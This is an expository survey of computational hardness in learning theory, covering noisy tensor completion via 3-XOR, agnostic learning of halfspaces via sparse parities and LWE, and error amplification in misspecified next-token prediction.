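1. Take 200,000 equations, a fifth of d^(3/2), turn them into examples and split them into two halves.
2. Run the learner on the first half. Replace any prediction above 1 by 1 and any below −1 by −1, which never increases the loss because the labels are ±1.
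3. Measure the average square loss on the second half. Output "planted" if it is below 0.7, and "random" otherwise.

In a planted instance, the learner's excess risk is at most 10,000/100,000 = 0.1, so its risk is at most 0.5. In a random instance, the expected loss on new positions is at least 1. Each loss lies between 0 and 4, so the average of 100,000 losses has a standard deviation of at most 0.0063. The cut-off is more than thirty standard deviations from both 0.5 and 1.

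The calculation for random instances fails at positions that occur in both halves, because the learner may have memorized the label. But the table has 10^12 positions, so the expected number of positions the halves share is 10^5 × 10^5 / 10^12 = 0.01, and they almost always share none.

For the general theorem, let each half contain n = d^(3/2 − ε/2) examples. A guarantee of C·d^(3/2 − ε)/n then bounds the excess risk by C·d^(−ε/2), which tends to zero. The expected number of coincidences is n²/d³ = d^(−ε), which also tends to zero. The test therefore succeeds with 2n equations, fewer than d^(3/2) by a power of d, which contradicts the conjecture. The proof needs the conjecture only for savings of this size, so an algorithm that saved only a logarithmic factor would not invalidate it.

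Foster and Risteski use a more conservative cut-off, 1 − γ⁴/2 with γ = 1 − 4η, which is about 0.94 at η = 0.1. It has to work for every η below 1/4, including values where the planted risk 4η is very close to 1.

The hard instances satisfy most of the conditions that usually make completion easier. The positions are uniformly random. The hidden tensor has rank one, so it is orthogonal, and its entries all have the same size, which makes it as incoherent as possible.

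### Noise rates above 1/4

The condition η < 1/4 is needed because the proof compares the learner with a ⊗ a ⊗ a itself. At η = 1/4 that tensor has risk 1, no better than predicting 0 everywhere. But the learner must compete with every rank-one tensor, including a shrunken copy c·(a ⊗ a ⊗ a). This copy has loss (1 − c)² at an unflipped position and (1 + c)² at a flipped one, so its risk is

(1 − η)(1 − c)² + η(1 + c)² = 1 − 2c(1 − 2η) + c².

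The best choice is c = 1 − 2η, which gives a risk of 1 − (1 − 2η)². At η = 0.1, multiplying every entry by 0.8 lowers the risk from 0.4 to 0.36.

| Flip rate η | Risk of a ⊗ a ⊗ a | Risk of the shrunken copy | Lowest expected risk on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.96 | 1 |

The shrunken copy has risk below 1 for every η below 1/2, so the same test works at any fixed noise rate if the cut-off is 1 − (1 − 2η)²/2. The condition in the published theorem therefore seems to be there only to simplify the proof. Dropping it also weakens the hardness assumption, because hardness at a low noise rate implies hardness at every higher one. This follows from adding noise to an instance (flipping each right-hand side again with probability 1/4 turns η = 0.1 into η = 0.3). Nobody has derived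 the converse.

### Permanent noise and fresh noise

Foster and Risteski present the theorem as a lower bound for agnostic learning. Their proof also implies the same hardness when the problem is well-specified, although they do not draw this conclusion.

In this construction, the noise is fixed for each position. If the label at position (1, 2, 4) is flipped, every draw of that position has the flipped label. The labels are therefore a fixed function of the position. This function is not a low-rank tensor, so the problem is misspecified.

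If noise instead flips the label independently at every draw, with the same probability of 0.1, the mean label at each position is 0.8·a_i·a_j·a_k. This is a rank-one tensor, and the noise around it has mean zero at every position, so the problem is now well-specified. Where the mean is +0.8, for example, the noise is +0.2 with probability 0.9 and −1.8 with probability 0.1, which averages to zero.

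The two versions differ only if some position occurs at least twice in the data. Among 200,000 random draws from 10^12 positions, the expected number of pairs that share a position is 0.02. With probability at least 98%, no two draws share a position, and the data then have exactly the same distribution under both kinds of noise. So no algorithm, whatever its running time, can do more than slightly better than guessing at telling the two versions apart.

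Suppose a polynomial-time learner has a guarantee only for well-specified problems. With fresh noise, its risk is close to 0.36, and the hold-out test detects the planted instance. Data with permanent noise are almost indistinguishable from these data, so the test also detects the planted instance when the noise is permanent, which contradicts the conjecture. The probability of a repeat is at most of order n²/d³, so the argument covers all sample sizes smaller than d^(3/2) by a factor of a power of d.

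So misspecification is not what makes tensor completion hard in that range. This fits the result of Xia and colleagues, whose algorithm for well-specified problems also needs about d^(3/2) examples for its error bound to apply.

Noise, by contrast, is essential to the lower bound. Without it, Gaussian elimination finds the signs in a ⊗ a ⊗ a. Logarithms also turn the sizes of the nonzero entries of any rank-one tensor into linear equations. *Simple and Nearly-Optimal Sampling for Rank-1 Tensor Completion via Gauss-Jordan* (2024) bases a completion method on this kind of elimination.

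### Beyond d^(3/2) examples

A formula such as d^(3/2)/n describes the excess risk at every sample size, but the proof tests the learner only at sample sizes just below d^(3/2), so what the theorem rules out is limited. Foster and Risteski do not discuss this limit, which again follows from the proof.

Neither the theorem nor the conjecture rules out a polynomial-time learner that is useless up to n = d^(3/2) and has excess risk d/n for larger n. Running the test with more equations would not rule it out either, because known polynomial-time algorithms already distinguish planted from random instances with that many equations at a fixed noise rate.

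To get a lower bound for larger samples, one can weaken the signal as the sample grows. Bresler and Harbuzova study noisy k-XOR with many equations and a small bias ρ = 1 − 2η, using fresh noise for each equation. For three unknowns per equation and any number of equations m between d^(3/2) and d³, the problem is believed to be hard for polynomial-time algorithms when

m·ρ² is well below d^(3/2).

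If this belief is correct, the hold-out test applies to the larger samples too. For example, suppose d = 10,000, there are n = 10^8 training examples and as many test examples, and ρ = 0.05, so noise flips 47.5% of the labels. Then m·ρ² is 500,000, half of d^(3/2). The best rank-one tensor has risk 1 − ρ² = 0.9975. A learner with excess risk d/n = 0.0001 would have risk of at most 0.9976, compared with at least 1 on random labels. The held-out average has a standard deviation of at most 0.0002, so the test would detect this difference.

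With ρ² = d^(3/2 − ε)/n, the same calculation gives a lower bound for all n from d^(3/2) up to nearly d³, but it requires an assumption about weak signals that Foster and Risteski's conjecture does not include. Under that assumption, no polynomial-time learner could guarantee an excess risk below about half of d^(3/2 − ε)/n. For rank one, the known agnostic rate would then be optimal for all n in that range, up to factors smaller than any power of d.

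Since the noise is fresh, this stronger bound also applies to well-specified problems. It is compatible with the d/n rate of Xia and colleagues, because their algorithm achieves that rate when the signal is about as strong as the noise, but not for very faint tensors. The algorithm starts from a d × d matrix of label products. For the mean tensor ρ·(a ⊗ a ⊗ a), the useful part of this matrix has norm about n²ρ²/d³, and the noise has norm about n/d^(3/2). The useful part is larger only if n·ρ² exceeds d^(3/2), which is the same threshold as in the hardness assumption.

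A similar condition appears for confidence intervals on predictions. *Statistical Inference in Tensor Completion* (Ma and Xia, 2024) considers weighted sums of the entries of a low-rank tensor, such as the average rating a user would give to a group of items. When the noise is independent with mean zero, the paper's efficient method needs both more data and a stronger signal than would be needed without a limit on computing time.

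If a misspecified table contains a strong rank-one signal and the learner has more than d^(3/2) examples, the best proven agnostic guarantee is d^(3/2)/n, while a well-specified problem with an equally strong signal allows d/n. No known lower bound shows that this difference is unavoidable, even under the stronger assumption.

### Barak and Moitra's earlier lower bound

Barak and Moitra had already connected tensor completion with 3-XOR, but through refutation. Their lower bound concerns learners that search the unit ball of some norm, suitably scaled, and whose error analysis relies on the Rademacher complexity of that ball. Suppose that a computer can evaluate the norm in polynomial time, that every tensor a ⊗ a ⊗ a made from signs lies in the ball, and that all entries of tensors in the ball are bounded. The norm then gives a refutation algorithm for 3-XOR, as the nuclear norm would if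 it were easy to compute:

1. Write the m right-hand sides into a table Z at the positions of their triples, with zeros everywhere else.
2. Among all tensors X in the ball, find the largest value of (1/m)·Σ Z_ijk·X_ijk.
3. Output one half plus half of that value as an upper bound on the share of equations that any assignment can satisfy.

The bound is always valid. For example, if an assignment satisfies 60% of the equations, its tensor is in the ball and gives the value 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the output is at least 0.6. On a random instance, the expected maximum in step 2 is the Rademacher complexity of the ball. If this complexity is small for m examples, the output is close to one half, and the algorithm has refuted the instance.

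A norm that performed well with d^(3/2 − ε) examples would therefore give a way to refute random 3-XOR with the same number of equations, up to a logarithmic factor. A conversion that goes back to Feige extends this result to refuting random 3CNF formulas, a problem known as random 3-SAT. Barak and Moitra conclude that if refuting random 3-SAT is hard below d^(3/2) clauses, this kind of analysis cannot give an error of order √(d^(3/2 − ε)/n) for any efficiently computable norm.

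This claim is narrower than Foster and Risteski's. It rules out only one way of designing and analysing learners, so a learner that works differently could still succeed. Barak and Moitra's theorem therefore does not support the broader reading by Xia and colleagues, who describe it as evidence that every polynomial-time estimator fails with O(d^(3/2 − ε)) entries if refuting random 3-SAT is hard. The hold-out test does support that conclusion, but only on the assumption that distinguishing is hard.

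Foster and Risteski make a stronger assumption than Barak and Moitra, since refutation is at least as hard as distinguishing. This assumption lets them prove a result about all efficient learners.

The choice of loss matters less. Barak and Moitra use the absolute loss, under which a ⊗ a ⊗ a has risk 2η, and every learner has expected risk at least 1 when the labels are random. The hold-out test therefore works for every η below 1/2 without shrinking. Under the distinguishing assumption, the test rules out the slow rate √(d^(3/2 − ε)/n) for all polynomial-time learners, because this rate also tends to zero at n = d^(3/2 − ε/2). Barak and Moitra describe the planted problem, with a sixteenth of the labels flipped, but they use it to introduce refutation, not to derive a bound for arbitrary learners.

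Another result, which needs no hardness assumption, concerns the sum-of-squares relaxations of the nuclear norm. Both known agnostic methods use the degree-6 relaxation. With d^(3/2 − ε) examples, the Rademacher complexity of the relaxed ball stays close to 1 even when the degree is almost as large as d^(2ε). With d^1.4 examples, for instance, any degree up to nearly d^0.2 is too low, although solving a relaxation of that degree takes more than polynomial time. Raising the degree to a larger constant therefore cannot bring this method below d^(3/2) examples.

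### Tables with more than three indices

The same translation from equations to entries works for equations in k unknowns and tables with k indices. *Near-Optimal Time-Sparsity Trade-Offs for Solving Noisy Linear Equations* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2024) uses a related translation to connect completion with lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in a regular grid of points. It replaces equations modulo 2 with equations modulo a larger number, with small errors in the right-hand sides. If a standard lattice problem takes exponential time in the worst case, even for quantum computers, then completing noisy tensors of rank 2^(k−1) with k indices of size d takes time at least about d^(k/(log k·(log k + log log d))), up to a constant in the exponent.

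This bound holds however many entries the learner observes, even if it only has to answer queries about single entries instead of writing out the whole table. But it rules out polynomial-time algorithms only when k grows with d. For tables with three indices, the lower bound still depends on 3-XOR.

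## Sparse parities and the cost of learning halfspaces

In tensor completion, a polynomial-time learner can make up for its disadvantage by using more data, but nobody knows a comparable remedy for halfspaces. Under Daniely's K-XOR assumption, more data does not help if the inputs may have any distribution. Part of the difficulty remains even when the learner knows in advance that the inputs are uniformly random bits or independent Gaussian numbers.

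### Clean labels

A halfspace predicts +1 when a weighted sum w·x exceeds a threshold θ, and −1 otherwise. If some halfspace produced all the labels, each example (x, y) gives a linear inequality in the unknown weights and threshold, y·(w·x − θ) ≥ 0. Linear programming can solve these inequalities in polynomial time, and about n/ε examples are enough for error ε in n dimensions. Klivans and Kothari (2014), in *Embedding Hard Learning Problems into Gaussian Space*, also mention a 1998 algorithm that is efficient when noise flips each label independently with a fixed probability.

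Halfspaces are therefore easy to learn when the problem is well-specified. In tensor completion, the 3-XOR argument applied to both well-specified and misspecified problems, but the hard cases for halfspaces are all misspecified, with labels that follow a rule that only slightly resembles a halfspace.

### A parity of three bits

If we write bits as +1 and −1, the parity of three bits is the product x1·x2·x3. Their majority is a halfspace because it is the sign of x1 + x2 + x3. Both depend only on how many of the bits are −1.

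| Number of −1s | Inputs | Majority | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 1 | 3 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | +1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The majority differs from the parity on six of the eight inputs, so the opposite halfspace, the sign of −x1 − x2 − x3, agrees with the parity on those six. The same fact appears in the formula

majority = (x1 + x2 + x3)/2 − x1·x2·x3/2.

On uniform bits, each variable has zero correlation with the parity, so the majority has correlation −1/2 with the parity and the opposite halfspace has correlation +1/2.

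Suppose the labels are a parity of three unknown bits among n, with 10% of the labels flipped. Some halfspace disagrees with the parity a quarter of the time, so its error is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.3. An agnostic learner with excess error 0.1 must then return a predictor with error at most 0.4. On coin-toss labels every predictor has error 0.5, so the hold-out test detects the parity. The test works for any excess error below 0.2.

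The learner can also be used to find the three bits. Kalai, Klivans and colleagues (2006), in *Agnostically Learning Halfspaces*, delete one coordinate from every example and run the learner on the rest. If the deleted bit belongs to the parity, the remaining bits carry no information about the label, so the learner cannot beat guessing. Otherwise, the halfspace with error 0.3 is still available. Running this test once for each of the n coordinates reveals the whole subset.

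The reduction proves nothing about hardness for parities of three bits, since a computer can check all 166 million triples of 1,000 bits, but it matters for larger parities.

### Larger parities and smaller excess error

For five bits, consider the 16 inputs with at most two −1s, on which the majority is +1. The parity is +1 on 1 + 10 = 11 of them and −1 on the other 5. The surplus is 6 out of 16, and the other half of the inputs mirrors this half, so the correlation is 6/16 = 0.375. In general, the contributions from different numbers of −1s alternate in sign and largely cancel, leaving a surplus that comes from the middle. For odd k the correlation has size

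C(k−1, (k−1)/2) / 2^(k−1) ≈ 0.8/√k,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For even k, a halfspace with a slightly shifted boundary does about as well.

At 10% noise, the best halfspace therefore has error at most about 1/2 − 0.32/√k. A learner with excess error ε beats guessing on such labels when ε is below 0.32/√k, or equivalently, when the parity has fewer than about 0.1/ε² bits. This limit is 9 bits for ε = 0.1, about 40 for ε = 0.05, and about 1,000 for ε = 0.01.

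If finding a noisy parity of k bits takes time n^Ω(k), as the sparse-parity conjecture states, then agnostic learning of halfspaces on uniform bits takes time

n^Ω(1/ε²).

Kalai and colleagues also consider ordinary learning parity with noise, where the hidden parity may involve up to n bits and ε must therefore be of order 1/√n. A learner with running time n^O(1/ε^(2−β)), for some β > 0, would solve this problem in time about 2^(n^(1−β/2)), ignoring logarithms in the exponent. This would be far faster than the 2^O(n/log n) of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman. The argument only covers very small ε, so for a moderate ε such as 0.05, the evidence comes from sparse parities.

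In the hard instances with ε = 0.01, the best halfspace errs on about 49% of the examples, so few people would choose halfspaces for such data. Dachman-Soled, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Approximate resilience, monotonicity, and the complexity of agnostic learning*, point out that the bound applies only when the best error is at least 1/2 − ε. The bound leaves open whether learning is easier when some halfspace is right 90% of the time.

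### L1 polynomial regression

The matching algorithm, also from Kalai and colleagues, fits a polynomial instead of a halfspace. For a chosen degree D it works as follows.

1. Expand every example into the list of all products of at most D of its coordinates, about n^D numbers.
2. Find the polynomial p of degree at most D that minimises the average of |p(x) − y| over the examples. This is a linear program.
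3. Choose the threshold t between −1 and 1 for which the sign of p(x) − t makes the fewest errors on the examples, and output that rule.

The third step turns a good fit into a good classifier by thresholding p(x). Suppose a label is +1 and p(x) = 0.4. A threshold drawn uniformly from [−1, 1] misclassifies x only if it falls between 0.4 and 1, which happens with probability 0.3, half the distance between p(x) and the label. So a random threshold has an expected error rate of at most half the average of |p(x) − y|, and the best threshold does at least as well.

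We still need to bound that average. Let c be the best halfspace, with error opt, and suppose that some polynomial p* of degree D satisfies E|p*(x) − c(x)| ≤ ε. The distance |c(x) − y| is 2 where c is wrong and 0 elsewhere, so its average is 2·opt. By the triangle inequality, the average of |p*(x) − y| is at most 2·opt + ε. The fitted polynomial's average distance from y on the examples is no larger than that of p*, and halving gives an error of at most opt + ε/2. The other ε/2 allows for the difference between the examples and the distribution.

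The absolute value is essential because when an adversary flips the label of x, |p(x) − y| changes by at most 2, but (p(x) − y)² changes by 4·|p(x)|, which can be very large. For the older "low-degree" method, which amounts to least squares on uniform bits, Kalai and colleagues could guarantee only an error of at most 8·opt + ε, which is worse than random guessing when opt = 10%.

The running time depends on how large D must be. The original analysis bounded the squared distance between polynomial and halfspace by ε², which takes degree of order 1/ε⁴ and gives time n^O(1/ε⁴). Later analyses bounded the absolute distance directly. Degree of order 1/ε² is then enough, up to logarithmic factors for uniform bits, so the time falls to about

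n^O(1/ε²).

This matches the lower bound from sparse parities up to constants and logarithms in the exponent. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives a faster algorithm with a weaker guarantee, but still lists L1 regression as the best method for excess error ε on uniform bits.

The method is impractical for small ε. With n = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and a degree of exactly 1/ε² = 100, each example expands into more than 10^139 products. A support vector machine with a polynomial kernel avoids writing out the products, and Kalai and colleagues show that a slight variant of it has the same guarantee. But their analysis requires n^O(D) examples, so the kernel saves no time.

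The same algorithm works for other classes when low-degree polynomials approximate their rules well. Polynomials of degree about √n approximate conjunctions accurately at every input, so the algorithm learns them agnostically under any input distribution, though not in polynomial time.

### Why better algorithms of the same kind are unlikely

Dachman-Soled and colleagues explain why nobody has improved on L1 regression. They consider statistical-query algorithms, which work from averages over the distribution instead of individual examples. Such an algorithm can query any average it can compute from an example, such as that of y·x1·x4, and receives the value to within a small tolerance. L1 regression can be implemented this way, as can all known learning techniques except Gaussian elimination, which fails with even a little noise.

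The proof starts from a duality. Suppose no polynomial of degree D comes closer to a rule c than an average distance of 1 − α. Then there is a function g, with values between −1 and 1, that is within average distance α of c and has zero correlation with every parity of at most D bits. If g generates the labels (a value of 0.2 means +1 with probability 0.6), c predicts them fairly well, yet every low-degree average that an algorithm might query is zero.

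A learner could memorise one such function, but if c depends on relatively few of the n bits, copies of it on different sets of bits form a large family of nearly uncorrelated functions. A statistical-query algorithm then needs time n^Ω(D) to identify the one that produced the labels. So for classes that allow such renaming of variables, the degree that L1 regression needs also determines the running time that every statistical-query algorithm needs. This argument requires no unproven assumption, but it covers only statistical-query algorithms.

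### From bits to Gaussian inputs

The parity reduction produces bits, so it does not directly apply to Gaussian inputs. Klivans and Kothari convert each bit to a Gaussian by drawing a Gaussian number, taking its absolute value and multiplying it by the bit. The result is an exactly Gaussian vector whose signs are the original bits. They keep the label unchanged, so it is now a noisy product of the signs of k hidden coordinates. The deletion test still works if some halfspace correlates with this product.

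The natural candidate is again the sign of the sum of the k coordinates, or its opposite, but its correlation with the parity is much smaller for Gaussian inputs than for bits. The sum of k bits determines how many of them are −1, and therefore the parity. When the coordinates are Gaussian, a few large ones can outweigh many small ones, so the sum gives little information about how many are negative.

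| Size of parity | Correlation, bits | Correlation, Gaussian | Excess error needed, bits | Excess error needed, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.175 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.049 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.005 | 0.11 | 0.002 |

The last two columns assume 10% noise. Klivans and Kothari prove that the correlation with Gaussian inputs falls exponentially in k, as 2^(−Θ(k)). At ε = 0.01, a learner would detect parities of about 1,000 bits on the cube but only 5 bits after the conversion. The lower bound accordingly drops from n^Ω(1/ε²) to

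n^Ω(log(1/ε)).

This lower bound still rules out a running time polynomial in both n and 1/ε, which had been an open question for Gaussian inputs. But its exponent is exponentially smaller than the upper bound's. A better analysis of the same instances cannot close this gap, because searching over all parities of size about log(1/ε) solves them in time n^O(log(1/ε)).

### Alternating strips and learning with errors

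*Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* notes that for even k, the product of k signs equals, up to sign, the cosine of (π/2)·(x1 + … + xk). The parity flips each time the sum moves by 2. Since the sum has standard deviation √k, rescaling it to standard deviation 1 puts the flips 2/√k apart. The labels therefore form alternating strips along the direction of the sum, and a halfspace gains an advantage of about the width of one strip.

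Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2023), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression*, build such strips directly in Gaussian space. They choose a hidden unit vector s and a period T, and label x by whether s·x, plus a little noise, falls in the first or second half of its period. In Tiegel's construction, labels also alternate along a hidden direction, but the points lie in thin layers. Here the strips fill the space, so the inputs are exactly Gaussian.

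Some halfspace beats guessing by an advantage of order T. For example, if T = 0.3 and we ignore the noise, the labels are +1 when s·x lies between 0 and 0.15. Suppose one halfspace predicts +1 when s·x is above 0.05, and another predicts +1 when s·x is below 0.1. Between 0.05 and 0.1, a region with probability about 0.02, both correctly predict +1. Everywhere else they disagree, so exactly one of them is wrong. Their error rates therefore add up to about 0.98, and one of them has error at most about 0.49.

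The hardness result relies on the assumed difficulty of learning with errors (LWE), a standard problem in cryptography. Each example is a random vector of integers modulo q, labelled with its inner product with a secret vector plus a small error, again modulo q. LWE is the counterpart of learning parity with noise for a larger modulus. Diakonikolas and colleagues assume that distinguishing these labels from uniformly random ones takes more than 2^(n^β) time for every constant β < 1. A chain of reductions replaces the integer vectors with Gaussian ones. Under this assumption, no faster algorithm can then distinguish the labels in the strips from coin tosses.

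The standard LWE problem produces strips only about 1/√n wide. It therefore covers only ε of order 1/√n, much as ordinary parity with noise does on bits. To obtain wider strips, Diakonikolas and colleagues improve a reduction by Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan that starts from a secret with only k nonzero entries. This gives ε of order 1/√(k·log n) and a running time of at least n^(k^β). In terms of ε, the lower bound is

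n^Ω((1/(ε·√(log n)))^α) for every constant α < 2,

up to a cap of 2^(n^0.99), since exhaustive search takes time only about 2^n. When ε is a small power of 1/n, the exponent is close to the 1/ε² of L1 regression. At ε = 1/log n the factor √(log n) matters more. There the upper bound has an exponent of order (log n)², the LWE bound has an exponent of nearly log n, and the bound of Klivans and Kothari has one of order log log n.

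The theorem requires ε < 1/(log n)^(1/2+c) for some constant c > 0, so it does not apply to a fixed ε such as 0.01. For fixed ε and Gaussian inputs, the best known lower bound for unrestricted algorithms is still the one from sparse parities, with exponent log(1/ε). *Near-Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLUs* (2020) proved a stronger bound of n^Ω(1/ε) for statistical-query algorithms, using labels that follow lists of k halfspaces and have correlation at least 1/(2k) with a single halfspace. Later work raised the exponent to 1/ε².

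Recent algorithms for LWE do not contradict the assumption. In *Provably Subexponential Algorithms for Bounded-Error LWE with Few Samples*, Lin and Vasudevan (2026) prove a running time of 2^O(n/ln ln n), which is still above 2^(n^β) for every β < 1. Their result also applies to LWE with errors much smaller than the order-√n errors in the assumption.

### More data does not remove the barrier

L1 regression uses far more than the roughly n/ε² examples that suffice without a time limit, but the lower bounds do not depend on a shortage of data. The sparse-parity conjecture allows unlimited examples. The LWE assumption of Diakonikolas and colleagues allows 2^O(n^β), as many as an algorithm has time to read. For rules that depend on few bits, *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) shows hardness under a weaker assumption, which allows only about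 n·log n LWE samples. For halfspaces, there is no known threshold like d^(3/2) beyond which extra examples make the problem easy.

For any fixed ε, the running time is polynomial in n, but the exponent quadruples each time ε is halved. An algorithm with running time n^C can reach an excess error of order 1/√C, up to logarithmic factors, and the sparse-parity conjecture implies that no algorithm with this running time can reach a smaller order on uniform bits. If ε shrinks as n grows, for example as 1/√(log n), the exponent grows too and the running time is no longer polynomial.

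This barrier is milder than the one for arbitrary input distributions, because a polynomial-time learner can get within 1%, or any other fixed amount, of the best halfspace's error, although the polynomial may be enormous.

### Learners that output a halfspace

L1 regression is improper, because its output is the sign of a polynomial with perhaps n^(1/ε²) terms. Such a rule takes a lot of space to store and is slow to evaluate. For Gaussian inputs, a proper learner from 2021 first fitted a polynomial by least squares and then used it to find a halfspace. Its running time was n^O(1/ε⁴) + (1/ε)^O(1/ε⁶). In May 2026 *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* reduced this to

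n^O(1/ε²) + (1/ε)^O(1/ε^2.5).

The first term is the same as for L1 regression, and the second does not depend on the dimension. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the exponent of n falls from 10,000 to 100 and the other exponent from a million to about 316.

The new learner works in four steps.

1. Fit a polynomial P of degree about 1/ε² to the labels, using the logistic loss and two penalty terms.
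2. Measure how strongly P varies in each direction, by averaging the products of its partial derivatives in a matrix.
3. Keep only the eigenvectors of this matrix with large eigenvalues. They span a space V whose dimension depends on ε but not on n.
4. Search a fine grid of halfspaces whose normal vectors lie in V, and output the one with the fewest errors on fresh examples.

The logistic loss, like the absolute value in L1 regression, grows only linearly for badly wrong predictions, so degree 1/ε² is enough, whereas least squares needs degree 1/ε⁴. One of the penalties discourages P from varying in many directions at once, which keeps V small.

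The search succeeds because directions outside V contain little useful information. If the best halfspace depends partly on such a direction, we can replace the input's coordinate in that direction with a fresh Gaussian number and average over it. This loses little correlation with the labels, because otherwise a small change to P in that direction would have improved the fit, and P is already nearly optimal. Each fixed value of the Gaussian number gives a halfspace with its normal vector in V, and at least one of these halfspaces does as well as the average.

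When ε is at least 1/log n, the proper learner matches the running time of the improper one. When ε is below 1/(log n)², the second term dominates, and the proper learner takes time about 2^(1/ε^2.5), compared with about 2^(1/ε²) for the improper one, up to logarithmic factors in the exponents. The method also extends to arbitrary Boolean combinations of K halfspaces, for which the only earlier proper learner was brute-force search.

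A learner that can choose inputs and query their labels avoids the growing exponent of n. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) uses a proper learner of this kind for Gaussian inputs, with a running time polynomial in n/ε plus (1/ε)^O(1/ε⁶). Noisy parities are also easy to learn with such queries. To test whether a bit belongs to the hidden subset, the learner queries many pairs of inputs that differ only in that bit. At 10% noise, the two labels differ 82% of the time if the bit belongs to the subset and 18% of the time otherwise.

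## Misspecified sequence models: the gap in next-token prediction

Halfspaces are easy to learn when some halfspace produced the labels but hard otherwise. The same is true of models that generate sequences, such as language models, which output a long string of tokens (words or parts of words) instead of a single label. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies how the extra error caused by misspecification depends on the length of the string, with and without a limit on computing time.

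### Sequence models and Hellinger distance

An autoregressive model produces one token at a time. Given a context x, such as a question, it draws the first token from a distribution that depends on x, the second from one that depends on x and the first token, and so on. From here on H stands for the number of tokens and Π for the comparison class. The probability of a whole sequence is the product

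π(a1, …, aH | x) = π1(a1 | x) · π2(a2 | x, a1) · … · πH(aH | x, a1, …, aH−1).

The learner receives n sequences from an unknown target, for instance human writers or a larger model. Next-token prediction with the logarithmic loss (log-loss) chooses the model in Π that maximizes the sum of the log-probabilities of the observed tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, this is equivalent to maximum likelihood for whole sequences.

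Rohatgi and colleagues measure error by the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions P and Q over complete sequences,

D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(s) − √Q(s))².

The squared Hellinger distance is 0 if the distributions are equal and 2 if they never produce the same sequence. Small differences per token add up. For one toss, the squared distance between a fair coin and a coin with a 51% chance of heads is about 0.0001. For 10,000 tosses it is about 0.79, because the expected number of heads differs by 100, or two standard deviations.

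If a rule scores every generated sequence between 0 and 1, the learned model's average score is below the target's by at most the distance D. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) describes imitating an expert as essentially equivalent, in the worst case, to learning the expert's sequences in this distance.

An agnostic guarantee then has the form

D²(learned, target) ≤ C · (smallest D² of any model in Π) + ε(n),

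where C is the approximation factor and ε(n) tends to zero as the number of sequences grows. More data cannot reduce the first term, so a factor C that grows with H is a lasting cost of long sequences.

### When some model is correct

Foster, Block and Misra showed in 2024 that if Π contains the target, log-loss training has a guarantee that does not depend on H. The guarantee holds even though the model trains on prefixes from real text but generates from its own, so one early mistake can lead to others. This compounding is a common explanation for errors in long generated texts.

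The argument treats each sequence as a single observation. Let P be the target and Q a model at squared distance D² from it. Over sequences drawn from P, the expected value of √(Q(s)/P(s)) is 1 − D²/2. For n independent sequences, the product of these ratios has expected value (1 − D²/2)^n, which is at most e^(−nD²/2). By Markov's inequality, Q therefore has at least as high a likelihood as P with probability at most e^(−nD²/2). Adding this up over all models in Π shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen model satisfies

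D² ≤ 2·ln(|Π|/δ) / n.

With a million models, 10,000 sequences and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.0037 for sequences of any length, so the average score is at most 0.06 below the target's. Length can still matter indirectly, because ln|Π| grows in proportion to H if every position has its own parameters.

The proof compares every other model with the target. If the target is not in Π, training compares wrong models with each other, and the likelihoods of two wrong models can differ enormously on sequences that neither fits well.

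### How log-loss training chooses the wrong model

A small example, adapted from Rohatgi and colleagues, has sequences of 1,000 tokens and two contexts. The target always outputs a string of a's in the common context, which occurs 999 times in 1,000, and a string of b's in the rare one. The class contains two models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Common context | Always correct | First token wrong one time in five |
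| Rare context | Fair coin toss for every token | Always correct |
| Expected log-loss | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.002 | 0.21 |

Training selects B, even with unlimited data, although B's squared Hellinger distance is about a hundred times A's. B makes mistakes only at the first token, so no errors compound. The two measures rank the models differently because A's log-loss on the rare sequence is 1,000·ln 2, or about 693, whereas a context can add at most twice its own probability to the squared Hellinger distance. If the sequences were twice as long and the rare context half as frequent, the log-losses would barely change, but B's squared distance would be about two hundred times A's.

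The same failure occurs in a class with a single adjustable parameter. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two contexts share a parameter θ between 0 and 1. For H = 10,000, the rare context has probability 1/10,000 and its tokens are all 1s, so θ = 1 fits it best. In the common context the tokens are fair coin tosses, so θ = 0 fits best, but θ = 1 raises the probability of a 1 only from 0.5 to 0.5025. Moving θ from 0 to 1 lowers the rare context's contribution to the expected log-loss by about 0.38 and raises the common context's by about 0.13, so training chooses θ = 1. The squared distance is then about 0.06, compared with 0.0002 at θ = 0.

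Rohatgi and colleagues prove that log-loss training does no worse than this, up to a logarithmic factor. Suppose that the target never gives a token more than W times the probability that a model in Π gives it. At each step, the model's expected log-loss exceeds the target's by at most order log W times the squared distance between their next-token distributions. Each of these H squared distances is at most of the order of the squared distance between the whole-sequence distributions, so C is at most of order H·log W. Without a bound W, a single token to which the best model gives almost no probability can make C arbitrarily large.

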